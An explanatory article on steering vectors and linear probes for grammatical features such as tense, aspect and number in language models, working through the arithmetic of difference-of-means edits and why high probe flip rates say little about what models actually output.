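# Steering vectors for grammatical features in language models: when the edit works and when it fails

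## What does it mean to edit a grammatical feature inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. During that computation, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, which anyone with access to the network can change partway through. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to these lists to change one property of what the model represents or writes. Much of the work on steering has dealt with broad properties, such as sentiment or whether the model refuses requests. Grammatical features, such as past tense and plural number, are narrower, and a reader can usually tell from a sentence whether the edit worked.

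### Words and their grammatical forms

The words *walk*, *walked*, *jump* and *jumped* can be paired in two ways. *Walk* and *walked* are forms of one word, which linguists call a lexeme and dictionaries list under its base form, the lemma *walk*. *Walked* and *jumped* belong to different lexemes but share an inflection, the past tense. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use these four words to ask which grouping a language model's internals follow. A clean edit of tense changes the inflection and keeps the lexeme, so editing *walked* should give *walk* rather than *jumped*, which is a different word in the same tense.

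An inflectional feature is a grammatical property that a word's form marks. Tense places an event in time, as in *she drove her car* (past), *she drives her car* (present) and *she will drive her car* (future). Aspect describes how the event unfolds in time. *She is driving her car* presents the drive as ongoing, while *she has driven her car* presents it as complete. Number distinguishes *boy* from *boys*. Agreement means that one word's form matches another's, as in *the boy goes* but *the boys go*. Other words can separate the two, as in *the boy that holds the keys goes to the movies*, where *goes* matches *boy* even though *keys* is closer.

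English has three tenses and four aspects, which combine in twelve ways (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*). Many of these combinations take several words, such as *has been driving*, so a model has to get more than one word right to express them.

### Activations and directions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In Li and Subramani's English data, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B splits about 36% of words into multiple tokens, while BERT, a Google model from 2018, splits about 7%. The model then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

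These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector by itself. Each part adds its result to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write this as a running sum, which in words is:

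vector after a layer = vector before it + attention's update + MLP's update

The running vector for each token is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, an edit that a researcher adds at layer 10 stays in the sum and reaches every later layer, unless later updates cancel it.

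Suppose the activations of past-tense verbs differ from those of present-tense verbs by roughly the same vector, whichever verb it is. That shared difference is a direction in activation space. Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products measures how strongly the activation shows the feature. Adding the direction to an activation should make the model treat the word as more past. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features shared by several interacting subspaces.

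Tense and aspect seem to fit the approximation fairly well. Klerings and colleagues estimated a direction for each and found a cosine similarity of 0.02 between them, where 0 means a right angle. So in principle, one could move a sentence along the tense direction and barely change its aspect.

### What a probe can show

Researchers train a probe to find out whether activations carry a feature. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes an activation and outputs a label such as "past" or "plural". A linear probe computes the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Researchers fit the weights on words that people have labelled, then test the probe on other examples.

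High accuracy means that a probe can extract the information from the activation, but the model may not use it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested for both in BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. Linear probes could recover the number of nouns almost perfectly at all 12 layers. To test whether BERT used number for agreement, the researchers hid the verb in sentences like the one about the boy and the keys, and checked whether BERT gave *goes* a higher probability than *go*. They then erased number from the subject noun by training a probe, removing the part of the activation that lay along the probe's direction, and repeating this until no linear probe could find number. Erasure damaged agreement only up to layer 8. In the last four layers, probes could still recover number from the noun, but BERT no longer needed it there to choose the verb, because the information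 had already moved to other positions in the sentence.

The same experiments showed that BERT encodes number separately in nouns and verbs, so it has no single plural direction. Erasing the directions that encode number in verbs from the noun did not harm BERT's agreement, and erasing the noun directions at the verb's position had little effect.

Even the claim that a feature is present needs checking. *Walked* is a past form wherever it appears as a verb, so a probe can label it "past" by recognising the word, without detecting any general signal for past tense. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes this problem for grammatical categories in general. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure it. Each word form gets a random label that stays the same wherever the form occurs, so *walked* might always be labelled a preposition.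 A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Probe selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

Their part-of-speech tagging results on ELMo, an older model, show why this matters. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on real labels, but the MLP probe could have reached its score largely by memorising.

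Selectivity has critics too. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table that only stores the training labels solves the random task for every word it has seen, and that this task looks little like natural language. Selectivity is best used as a warning of possible memorisation, not as a measure of how much grammar a model has learned.

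### Inflection across the layers of 25 models

Li and Subramani applied both measures to 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, using grammatically annotated sentences in six languages: English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, they used the activation of a word's last token to train one probe to predict the word's inflection and another to predict its lexeme. The English data contain 54,816 words from 8,415 sentences, with 7,848 lemmas and 11,720 distinct forms.

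The English inflection labels fall into eight categories. Singular nouns make up 36.2% of the words, so always guessing "singular" would score about 36%. The rest are base forms of verbs (18.4%), plain adjectives such as *tall* (18.1%), plurals (13.3%), past forms (10.2%), third-person forms such as *walks* (2.6%), comparatives (0.7%) and superlatives (0.5%). There is no category for aspect, so the results cover number and past tense but not aspect.

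Linear probes recovered inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly every depth of every model. MLP probes were barely more accurate (0.977 against 0.974 halfway through Llama-3.1-8B), which suggests that the information lies along directions a linear method can find. The table gives linear-probe results for three of the models, with depth measured from 0% at the start of the network to 100% at its last layer. DeBERTa is a Microsoft model based on BERT, and Pythia is a family of open models built for research.

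| Model and measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, inflection accuracy | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, inflection selectivity | 0.041 | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.474 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lexeme accuracy | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Pythia-6.9B, inflection accuracy | 0.942 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.953 |
| Pythia-6.9B, inflection selectivity | 0.017 | 0.347 | 0.416 | 0.457 | 0.484 |
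| Pythia-6.9B, lexeme accuracy | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, inflection accuracy | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, inflection selectivity | 0.279 | 0.471 | 0.545 | 0.644 | 0.681 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, lexeme accuracy | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.309 |

Past the first layers, selectivity for inflection is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so memorised words cannot fully explain the probes' success. Selectivity is much lower at the start of the network, where the activation encodes little more than the word's identity. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the score on random labels, which for Llama-3.1-8B at 0% depth is 0.871, close to the 0.912 on real labels. A quarter of the way through the network, the score on random labels has dropped to 0.455, while accuracy on real labels has risen.

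The starting values are also lower in wider models, falling from 0.348 in the smaller BERT (768 numbers per token) to 0.131 in Google's Gemma-2-2B (2,304) and 0.041 in Llama-3.1-8B (4,096). A likely reason is that a probe on a wider model has more weights and can memorise more words.

Li and Subramani found an even clearer reason to report selectivity when they probed checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, starting from the first training step. Inflection accuracy was high throughout. A network has learned almost nothing about English after one step, so the early accuracy must come from word identity. Selectivity distinguished the later checkpoints from the early ones.

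Lexeme accuracy falls with depth, steeply in DeBERTa and only mildly in Llama-3.1-8B. The results for lexemes and inflection are not quite comparable, because the inflection probe chooses among eight categories and the lexeme probe among thousands of lemmas, many of them rare, and the probes had the most trouble with rare words. The later layers still carry information about the word. Halfway through the smaller BERT, an MLP probe recovered the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.808, compared with 0.665 for the linear probe, though the MLP probe's selectivity was lower and some of the gain may be memorisation. Word identity becomes harder to recover with a linear probe, while inflection stays easy. The pattern is broadly the same in the other five languages, with Turkish the weakest for inflection.

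### Three outcomes of an edit

If a linear probe can find inflection at almost any layer, a researcher has a candidate direction to add there. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes this way, to generate hypotheses that interventions such as steering then test. But "the edit worked" can refer to three different outcomes.

In one sense, editing a grammatical feature means changing the label a probe assigns to a word's activation. The researcher adds a vector to the activation of *walked*, runs the probe on the result, and checks whether the label changes from "past" to something else. Li and Subramani scored their steering experiments only this way and found that the labels nearly always changed. They state as a limitation that they did not measure what the models went on to output.

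Another is a change in the predicted next word. After *the men in the park*, a model should give *are* a higher probability than *is*, and an edit that removes the plural should make *is* more probable than *are*. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Pythia-70M, a very small model. They found that altering certain plural features on the noun switched the verb, but that other features marking the noun as plural had no effect on it.

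The most demanding outcome is changed text, where the model writes a whole sentence under steering that shows the new tense or aspect and remains well formed. Klerings and colleagues achieved this for tense in 94% and 96% of open-ended sentences, in two models at their best settings, but for aspect in only 66% and 51%. They also used probes for scoring, but they first fed the finished sentence back into the unedited model, so the score depended on the text and not on the added vector.

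An edit can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on the next. Moving an activation along a probe's weight direction will change the probe's score by arithmetic alone, even if later layers use a different copy of the feature or no longer use it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case outside grammar. In Qwen3 14B, linear methods could often recover a concept's place in a hierarchy, but the directions they found had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

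*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in grammar without editing any model. Across 32 models, the accuracy of probes for sentence structure did not predict how reliably a model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The paper also compared, case by case, whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one from subject to verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In the hardest test sets, the two results matched in only 40 to 60% of cases.

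An edit that produces the right next word can still fail over a whole text. A form like *has been driving* needs several correct tokens in a row, and adding the vector at every token can make the sentence drift off topic or repeat itself.

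## How is a steering vector for tense or number computed and applied?

A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations. To compute one that changes past tense to present, a researcher runs the model on examples of both tenses, records the activations at one layer, averages them for each tense, and subtracts the past average from the present average. To apply the vector, the researcher multiplies it by a chosen number and adds it to the activations at that layer during a new run, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

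### From labelled examples to a vector

The examples can be single words or whole sentences. Li and Subramani worked with words, using the same last-token activations as for their probes.

Klerings and colleagues gathered 692 annotated sentences with exactly one verb each. Some forms had fewer than ten examples, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write more, bringing the total to 1,543. After removing some examples of the common forms, they had 348 training sentences per tense and 261 per aspect. To get one vector per sentence at each layer, they summed the activations of its tokens and divided by the square root of the number of tokens.

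With the activations sorted by class, the basic formula is:

steering vector = average activation of the target class − average activation of the source class

This is the difference of means. Whatever the two classes have in common on average cancels out in the subtraction. To apply the vector, the researcher computes:

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

Here α is the steering strength. If α is 1, the activation moves by the average gap between the two classes. Many researchers first rescale the vector to length 1, so that α is the distance moved. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, does this. A strength of 5 can therefore mean five times the average gap in one paper and a distance of 5 in another.

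The researcher also has to decide which tokens to edit. Editing the word being probed is enough to test a probe. To steer generated text, which a model writes one token at a time, Klerings and colleagues edited the last token's activation at every step, so that each next-token prediction used an edited activation.

### How researchers arrived at this recipe

The first steering vectors for language models came from optimisation rather than averages. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for a vector that would make a small GPT-2 model produce one particular sentence. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, which changes numbers in small steps to improve a score, in this case the probability that GPT-2 gave to the target sentence. When they added the finished vector in the middle layers,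 GPT-2 reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, but every sentence needed its own optimised vector.

In the same paper, the researchers averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews and those of 100 negative ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They multiplied the difference by a number, λ, and added the result to the steering vector of a new sentence. For *the desserts were very bland*, a λ of 1 changed nothing, while 1.5 turned *bland* into *tasty*. When steering from positive to negative, the model kept repeating *bitter taste* at 1.5 and wrote *the taste is unpleasant* at 2.

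In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the optimisation. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the activations of a new prompt. Computing the vector takes two runs of the model and no training, but a vector from a single pair includes every difference between the two prompts, not just the intended one.

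Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, "A" and "B", one of which showed a behaviour such as flattering the user. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, and their formula was:

steering vector = average over all pairs of (activation with the answer that shows the behaviour − activation with the other answer)

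Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as taking the difference of means, but pairing changes which examples go into those means. Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so its content cancels. The answer letters differ within a pair, so they do not cancel, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for "A" and "B" always formed separate groups. The effect of the letter averages out only if "A" and "B" each mark the answer that shows the behaviour in about half the pairs.

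### Why the examples have to match

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, the first for tense and the second for topic. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and usually no single one stands for tense, but the arithmetic is the same. Let the past-tense examples average (4, 1) and the present-tense examples (1, 1). The vector from past to present is:

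(1, 1) − (4, 1) = (−3, 0)

Adding the steering vector to a past-tense verb at (3.5, 2) gives (0.5, 2), which brings the tense value close to the present average and leaves the topic value at 2.

Now suppose that the past-tense examples come from news reports and the present-tense ones from recipes, so that the present average is (1, 2). The vector becomes (−3, 1), and the edit moves the same verb to (0.5, 3). This changes the tense as intended, but it also changes the topic. A larger α would increase both changes. More examples from the same sources would only give a more precise estimate of the same vector, which mixes tense with topic.

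The remedy is to match the examples so that the two classes differ in the target feature and as little else as possible. For tense, a pair could be *she drove her car* and *she drives her car*. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built such pairs to test edits of number, for example *the parents near the cars were* and *the parent near the cars was*.

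Neither of the two main studies of grammatical steering matched its examples this closely. Li and Subramani averaged over words as they occurred in ordinary text. Klerings and colleagues balanced the number of sentences per class, but the content of the sentences differed between classes. More of the examples for rare forms also came from GPT-4o, so the vectors for those forms may partly reflect its style.

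Steering for tense sometimes also changes the topic, which contamination could explain. When Klerings and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a single sentence, the unsteered model wrote about a sunset over the ocean. It wrote about a new policy in schools when steered towards the future, and about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present. But contamination may not be the whole explanation, because the model seems to associate new policies with the future tense even without steering. It wrote about one in that tense in response to another prompt. Even an uncontaminated tense vector could change the topic if it changed the first few words.

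Even well-matched sentences can differ in length. *She has been driving her car* has six words and *She drives her car* has four. Suppose each word is one token and all tokens share a common component. Summing the activations and dividing by the square root of the number of tokens makes that component about 22% larger in the longer sentence. A vector for aspect could therefore also encode sentence length.

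### One class against the rest

Li and Subramani had eight inflection categories rather than two. In the appendix to their paper, they give this formula for the vector that steers towards category i:

s_i = mean_i − λ × (average of the other class means)

The vectors were added to the activations of 1,000 test words, with λ set to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100. When λ is 1, the added vector is the difference between the mean for one class and the mean for all the rest.

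For plural nouns, the rest consists of singular nouns and six categories of verbs and adjectives. All seven categories count equally, so the rare superlatives weigh as much as the very common singular nouns. The "plural" vector therefore probably moves a word towards being a noun as well as towards being plural. A vector from singular to plural would avoid most of the shift towards nouns.

The main text of the paper describes a different procedure, in which Li and Subramani take the difference between the means of two categories and call λ the "intervention strength". In the 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, λ did set the strength, because it multiplied the whole difference. In the appendix formula, λ multiplies only the subtracted means, so it weights those means rather than setting the steering strength.

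The two-number example shows how much this matters. With the matched averages, (4, 1) for past and (1, 1) for present, and a value of 5:

- As a true strength: 5 × (−3, 0) = (−15, 0)
- As a weight on the subtracted mean: (1, 1) − 5 × (4, 1) = (−19, −4)

The second vector changes the topic by −4, even though the two classes have the same average topic.

For eight categories, one can rearrange the formula to separate the two effects. If M is the average of all eight class means, then:

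s_i = (1 + λ/7) × (mean_i − M) − (λ − 1) × M

The first part points from the overall average towards the target category. The second part is the same for every target. When λ is 1, the second part is zero. When λ is 5, the first part is multiplied by about 1.7 and the second by about 4, and when λ is 100, the multipliers are about 15.3 and 99. So a larger λ pushes harder towards the target category, but it increases the second part much faster. If the experiments followed the appendix formula, their results at different values of λ do not show the effect of simply adding more of the same vector.

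### Adjusting for variation within a class

With more than two classes, each class can also have its own direction. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* for categories such as mammal, bird and fish. A single direction can only encode a two-way contrast, so they split a category into yes-or-no features, such as "is a bird" and "is not a bird". They wanted each direction to change the probability of its own concept without affecting separable concepts. Klerings and colleagues applied the method to sentences, with features such as "is past" and "is not past".

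The method starts from a class average and corrects it for how much the examples vary within the class. In the version that Klerings and colleagues used, the direction for a class is:

direction = (C⁺ × class mean) ÷ length of (C⁺ × class mean)

C is the covariance matrix of the class, which describes how much each number in the activation varies among the examples and which numbers vary together. C has no inverse here, because 1,543 sentences are too few to span 4,096 dimensions, so the formula uses a substitute, the pseudo-inverse C⁺. Multiplying by C⁺ in effect divides by the variance, so directions along which the examples differ a lot count for less. Dividing by the length then gives a vector of length 1.

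This can reduce contamination. The unmatched averages were (4, 1) for past and (1, 2) for present, with a midpoint of (2.5, 1.5). Measured from that midpoint, the present average is (−1.5, 0.5). If the present-tense examples have a variance of 1 in tense and 10 in topic, dividing each coordinate by its variance gives (−1.5, 0.05). Scaling this vector to length 1 and adding it with a strength of 3 moves the verb from (3.5, 2) to about (0.5, 2.1). The topic changes by about 0.1, compared with 1 for the plain difference of means.

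The correction can also make the vector worse. If nearly all the present-tense examples are recipes, their topic hardly varies. With a topic variance of 0.1, the same division gives (−1.5, 5), a vector that mostly changes the topic. The method helps when each class covers many topics, so it still needs varied, well-matched examples.

A further formula restores information about size, which the rescaling to length 1 removed:

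scaled direction = (direction · class mean) × direction

The dot product (multiply matching numbers, then add) measures how far the class average extends along the direction. Klerings and colleagues used these scaled vectors to study how models arrange tenses and aspects. When they projected test sentences onto the three tense directions, differences between tenses accounted for 72% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. The tense groups were distinct but overlapped somewhat. For steering, Klerings and colleagues returned to vectors of length 1 and searched for a suitable α.

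### Adding, subtracting and projecting

Once each tense has its own direction, there is more than one way to turn a past sentence into a present one. Klerings and colleagues compared three, where t is the target direction, s is the source direction and both have length 1:

| Method | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add the target | old activation + α × t |
| Add the target and subtract the source | old activation + α × t − α × s |
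| Add the target and remove the source component | old activation + α × t − (old activation · s) × s |

Suppose the past and present directions are at right angles, an activation has components (3, 0.5) along them, and α is 5. Adding the target gives (3, 5.5), which has a strong present signal but keeps the past signal. Subtracting the source as well gives (−2, 5.5), which has a negative amount of past. Adding the target and removing only the 3 units of past already there gives (0, 5.5). In the experiments, full subtraction often did more harm than good, and removing only the existing component mostly avoided this.

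A related weakness of simple addition, noted in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), is that it shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the property is already present. In the earlier example, the vector (−3, 0) moved a verb from (3.5, 2) to (0.5, 2), close to the present average. The same vector would move a verb at (6, 2) only to (3, 2), which is still closer to the past average. When a component is removed instead, the amount subtracted depends on the activation, though α still has to be large enough for the target signal to dominate.

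### Editing with sparse autoencoder features

The main alternative is to look for features first and work out afterwards which of them encode tense or number. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Brinkmann and colleagues trained one for Llama-3-8B and one for Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages, on activations from the middle layer for 250 million tokens of text. The autoencoder splits an activation as follows:

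activation = constant + f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + error

Each v is a feature's unit-length direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Most of the f values are zero. The error is what the autoencoder does not reproduce.

These features come without labels, so the researchers had to find the grammatical ones. They trained probes for properties such as number, gender and tense, and estimated how much each feature influenced each probe's output. For every property and language, they kept the 32 most influential features. They then inspected the text that activated the features shared between languages, and chose one feature for each property they wanted to edit.

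To make an edit, they set the chosen feature's f to a multiple of the highest value they had observed for it in a large text sample. They left the other features and the error term unchanged, then let the model continue from the modified activation. Dropping the error term would have deleted everything the autoencoder had failed to capture. They edited only the last token at each step, to avoid degenerate text.

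This procedure, called clamping, is closer to ordinary steering than it may seem. If c is the new value of the feature, the edit comes to:

new activation = old activation + (c − f) × v

This method still adds a vector, but the strength depends on how active the feature already is. The added vector is large for a word whose plural feature is weak and zero for a word whose plural feature already has the value c.

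Because this method does not subtract one set of labelled examples from another, the direction cannot reflect a difference in topic between them. However, some features are shared between grammatical properties. Brinkmann and colleagues found that singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their influential multilingual features, probably because many words, such as the French pronoun *il*, mark both at once. The average overlap across all pairs of properties was 13.9%.

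Clamping also required a lot of tuning. Brinkmann and colleagues usually had to set features to values well outside their normal range, and extreme values could make the model repeat one token indefinitely. They also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's output.

Difference of means may be a better default than sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer they tested. Another language model rated the steered responses for expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference of means, and asking for the concept in the prompt beat every steering method. This ranking may not hold for tense and number, because the concepts were mostly about content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and in the main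 comparison the researchers added feature directions instead of clamping them.

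## Why does steering almost always change what a probe reads?

Steering with a difference of means almost always changes a linear probe's label. The steering vector is the difference between two class averages, and a linear probe that separates the classes must give those averages different scores. Adding the vector therefore moves the probe's score towards the target class. This happens whether or not the model uses that direction, so a high rate of changed labels is weaker evidence than it seems.

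### The experiment

Li and Subramani steered their 1,000 test words layer by layer, at each of the five values of λ from 1 to 100. They then ran a probe on the edited activations and compared its output with its output before steering.

The researchers measured the flip rate, which is the share of test words whose probe label changes, and the mean probability change, which is how far the probe's confidence moves. In most models, the flip rate was between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer, and the mean probability change was above 0.95. They concluded from these results that inflectional information is "functionally accessible and modifiable".

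A label counts as flipped even if it changes to the wrong category, as when a researcher steers *walked* towards the plural and the probe then labels it a comparative. If the researchers had steered every word towards all eight categories, one edit in eight would have aimed at the category the word already had. A perfect method would have left those labels unchanged and scored only 0.875. The reported rates are higher, so the researchers probably left those cases out.

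### Why a linear probe changes its label

Suppose a linear probe separates past from present with a single score, where positive means past. Past-tense words score 1 on average and present-tense words score −1. The steering vector from past to present is the average present-tense activation minus the average past-tense activation, so adding it changes the score by −1 − 1 = −2.

Steering lowers every word's probe score by 2. If *walked* starts at 1.2, it ends at −0.8, and if *jumped* starts at 0.4, it ends at −1.6, so both now count as present tense. A past-tense word keeps its label only if it starts above 2, which is more than twice the average score for its class.

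The same holds for a probe with many categories. Let h be the activation, s the steering vector, W the probe's weights and b a constant for each category. The scores after steering are:

W(h + s) + b = (Wh + b) + Ws

The last term, Ws, does not contain h, so adding the vector shifts the probe's scores by the same amount for every word, including *walked* and *jumped*.

The direction of the shift is also predictable. With a linear probe, the score of an average activation equals the average of the individual scores. If the probe gives past-tense words higher scores on average than present-tense words, subtracting the average past-tense activation and adding the average present-tense activation must lower the score. This would hold even if the labels had nothing to do with grammar.

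### The arithmetic for eight categories

The following calculation of the size of the shift for Li and Subramani's eight English categories is derived from the formula in their appendix and is not a result from their experiments. It assumes an ideal linear probe, which gives each class's average a score of 1 for that class and 0 for the other seven.

In that formula, the vector is the target category's mean minus λ times the average of the other seven means. Adding it raises the target's score by 1 and lowers each of the other scores by λ/7. Take an average past-tense verb and steer it towards the third-person category, which contains forms such as *walks*:

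| Category | Score before | Score after | Score after, λ = 1 | Score after, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third person (target) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Past (original) | 1 | 1 − λ/7 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | −λ/7 | −0.14 | −0.71 |

The target ends up ahead of the original category by λ/7, so the label flips every time. The lead is 0.14 when λ is 1, 0.71 when λ is 5, and 14.3 when λ is 100.

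When λ is 1, though, the word keeps most of its past-tense score. The probe changes its label because the third-person score of 1 is higher than the remaining past-tense score of 0.86, but an average third-person verb would score 1 for third person and 0 for past. The edit counts as a complete success in the flip rate even though the edited activation looks like both third person and past tense.

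The mean probability change can show whether the target's lead is narrow or wide. Softmax, a common way to turn scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With the ideal scores, the target's probability after steering is only 0.26 when λ is 1, although the label has flipped. It is 0.39 when λ is 5 and 0.84 when λ is 20. Trained probes often produce scores that are further apart. If all the scores were ten times as large, the target's probability would be 0.81 when λ is 1. A mean probability change above 0.95 therefore suggests that the leads were wide, but it still describes only the probe.

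Real words also vary around their class average. Before steering, the original category leads the target by 1 on average, and the vector reduces that lead by 1 + λ/7. A word flips if its own lead was smaller than this reduction. If the leads follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 68% of words would flip when λ is 1, 99% when λ is 5, and practically all when λ is 10 or more.

So for a linear probe, the appendix formula makes flipping nearly certain when λ is about 5 or more, but not when it is 1. The two-category vector in the paper's main text works better at a strength of 1. It raises the target's score by 1 and lowers the original category's by 1, which leaves the target ahead by 1 instead of 0.14. With the same variation, more than 99.9% of words would flip.

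Given this calculation, saturation could also explain why Li and Subramani found similar flip rates at all five values of λ. Once nearly every word has crossed the boundary, a larger λ pushes the words further past it but can hardly raise the flip rate. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that the structure of the activations matters more than the size of the intervention.

### How an MLP probe differs

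This argument does not apply to an MLP probe, which computes weighted sums of the activation, passes them through a nonlinear step, and then computes the scores. A common nonlinear step replaces every negative sum with zero. The vector still changes each sum by the same amount for every word, but the effect on the scores depends on which sums were positive before the edit. The same vector could make the probe classify *walked* as present tense while it still classifies *jumped* as past tense.

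A high flip rate on an MLP probe is therefore a bit more informative, because it means one shift works for many different words even though the probe could have treated them differently. But the probe's accuracy already suggested much of this. MLP probes were barely more accurate than linear ones for inflection, so both probably draw similar boundaries between the categories, at least among natural activations.

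Steered activations may be unlike those the model produces naturally, in which case an MLP probe's accuracy may not predict how it labels them. As the steering vector gets longer, it outweighs the word's original activation. The vector then determines the sign of nearly all the probe's weighted sums, so every word gets the same label, which may or may not be the target.

In the appendix formula, a large λ also makes the vectors for different targets more alike, because the subtracted overall average becomes larger than the part that points towards the target. Subtracting the average lowers all eight of the ideal linear probe's scores equally, so it doesn't change that probe's prediction, but it can change an MLP probe's.

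### Two versions with different results

Li and Subramani posted the first version of their paper in June 2025 and revised it several times, and the steering results changed between versions. The final version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in San Diego.

The October 2025 version used an MLP probe to score the steering. Flip rates were high in most models, but in the Qwen2.5 models they dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 at about 10% depth, then recovered. The authors described these as middle layers, but 10% depth is around the third layer in a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. They linked the drop to the low dimensionality of the activations.

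The 2026 version used a linear probe to score the steering and reported a drop only in a different model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, at about 75% depth. Its abstract still states that steering is less effective in the middle layers of models that strongly compress their activations there.

Switching from an MLP probe to a linear probe could explain the change in Qwen2.5's result. Steering must shift a linear probe's scores by the same amount for every word, while an MLP probe can give an odd label to an activation unlike any in its training data. If the Qwen2.5 drop came from the MLP probe's response to unusual activations, it would disappear with a linear probe.

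This could happen if the MLP probe labelled nearly every steered word "singular". If the test words had the same proportion of singular nouns as the English data, all the other words would change label, giving a flip rate of about 0.64, which is within the range of the reported drop. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by listing the labels the probe gave after steering.

Subtracting the overall average cannot fully explain the drop, because that part of the vector vanishes when λ is 1, and the paper reports the same drop across all values of λ. At λ = 1, something else, such as a curved boundary between categories, must have made the edit less effective on the MLP probe.

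The change of probe is a less obvious explanation for the drop in DeBERTa, which appeared with a linear probe, the type that should be easiest to flip. The probe's accuracy on unedited words at that depth was 0.960, but an accurate probe can still have a low flip rate. For example, if the original category leads the target by 0.5 for half of the words and by 1.5 for the other half, the probe labels every word correctly and the average lead is 1. With the appendix formula and a λ of 1, the vector overcomes leads of up to 1.14, so only half of the words flip. With a λ of 5, it overcomes leads of up to 1.71, so all of them flip.

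If this is what happened in DeBERTa, the drop should disappear as λ grows. If the drop remains at λ = 100, the cause must be something else, such as a steering vector that does not match the difference the probe relies on. The procedure may also have changed in other ways between the versions, since the main text and the appendix describe different vectors.

Li and Subramani do not test whether the probe caused the difference. A simple test would be to save one set of steered activations from Qwen2.5 and DeBERTa and score it with both probes. If only the MLP probe shows the drop in Qwen2.5, the drop depends on that probe's decision boundaries. If both show it, something else changed between the two versions. Until someone runs this comparison, neither drop is good evidence that grammatical features are hard to edit at a particular layer.

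### What the flip rates can and cannot show

If one vector changes the probe's label for nearly every word in a category, the model must represent the differences between inflectional categories fairly consistently across words. This would not happen if each verb had a separate direction for its past tense. The finding fits with the high accuracy of linear probes, but adds little to what that accuracy already shows.

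The flip rates measure only how often the probe's prediction changes, so they cannot show that the model treats the edited word as having a new inflection. "Functionally accessible" is too strong a description because Li and Subramani, as they acknowledge, did not measure model outputs.

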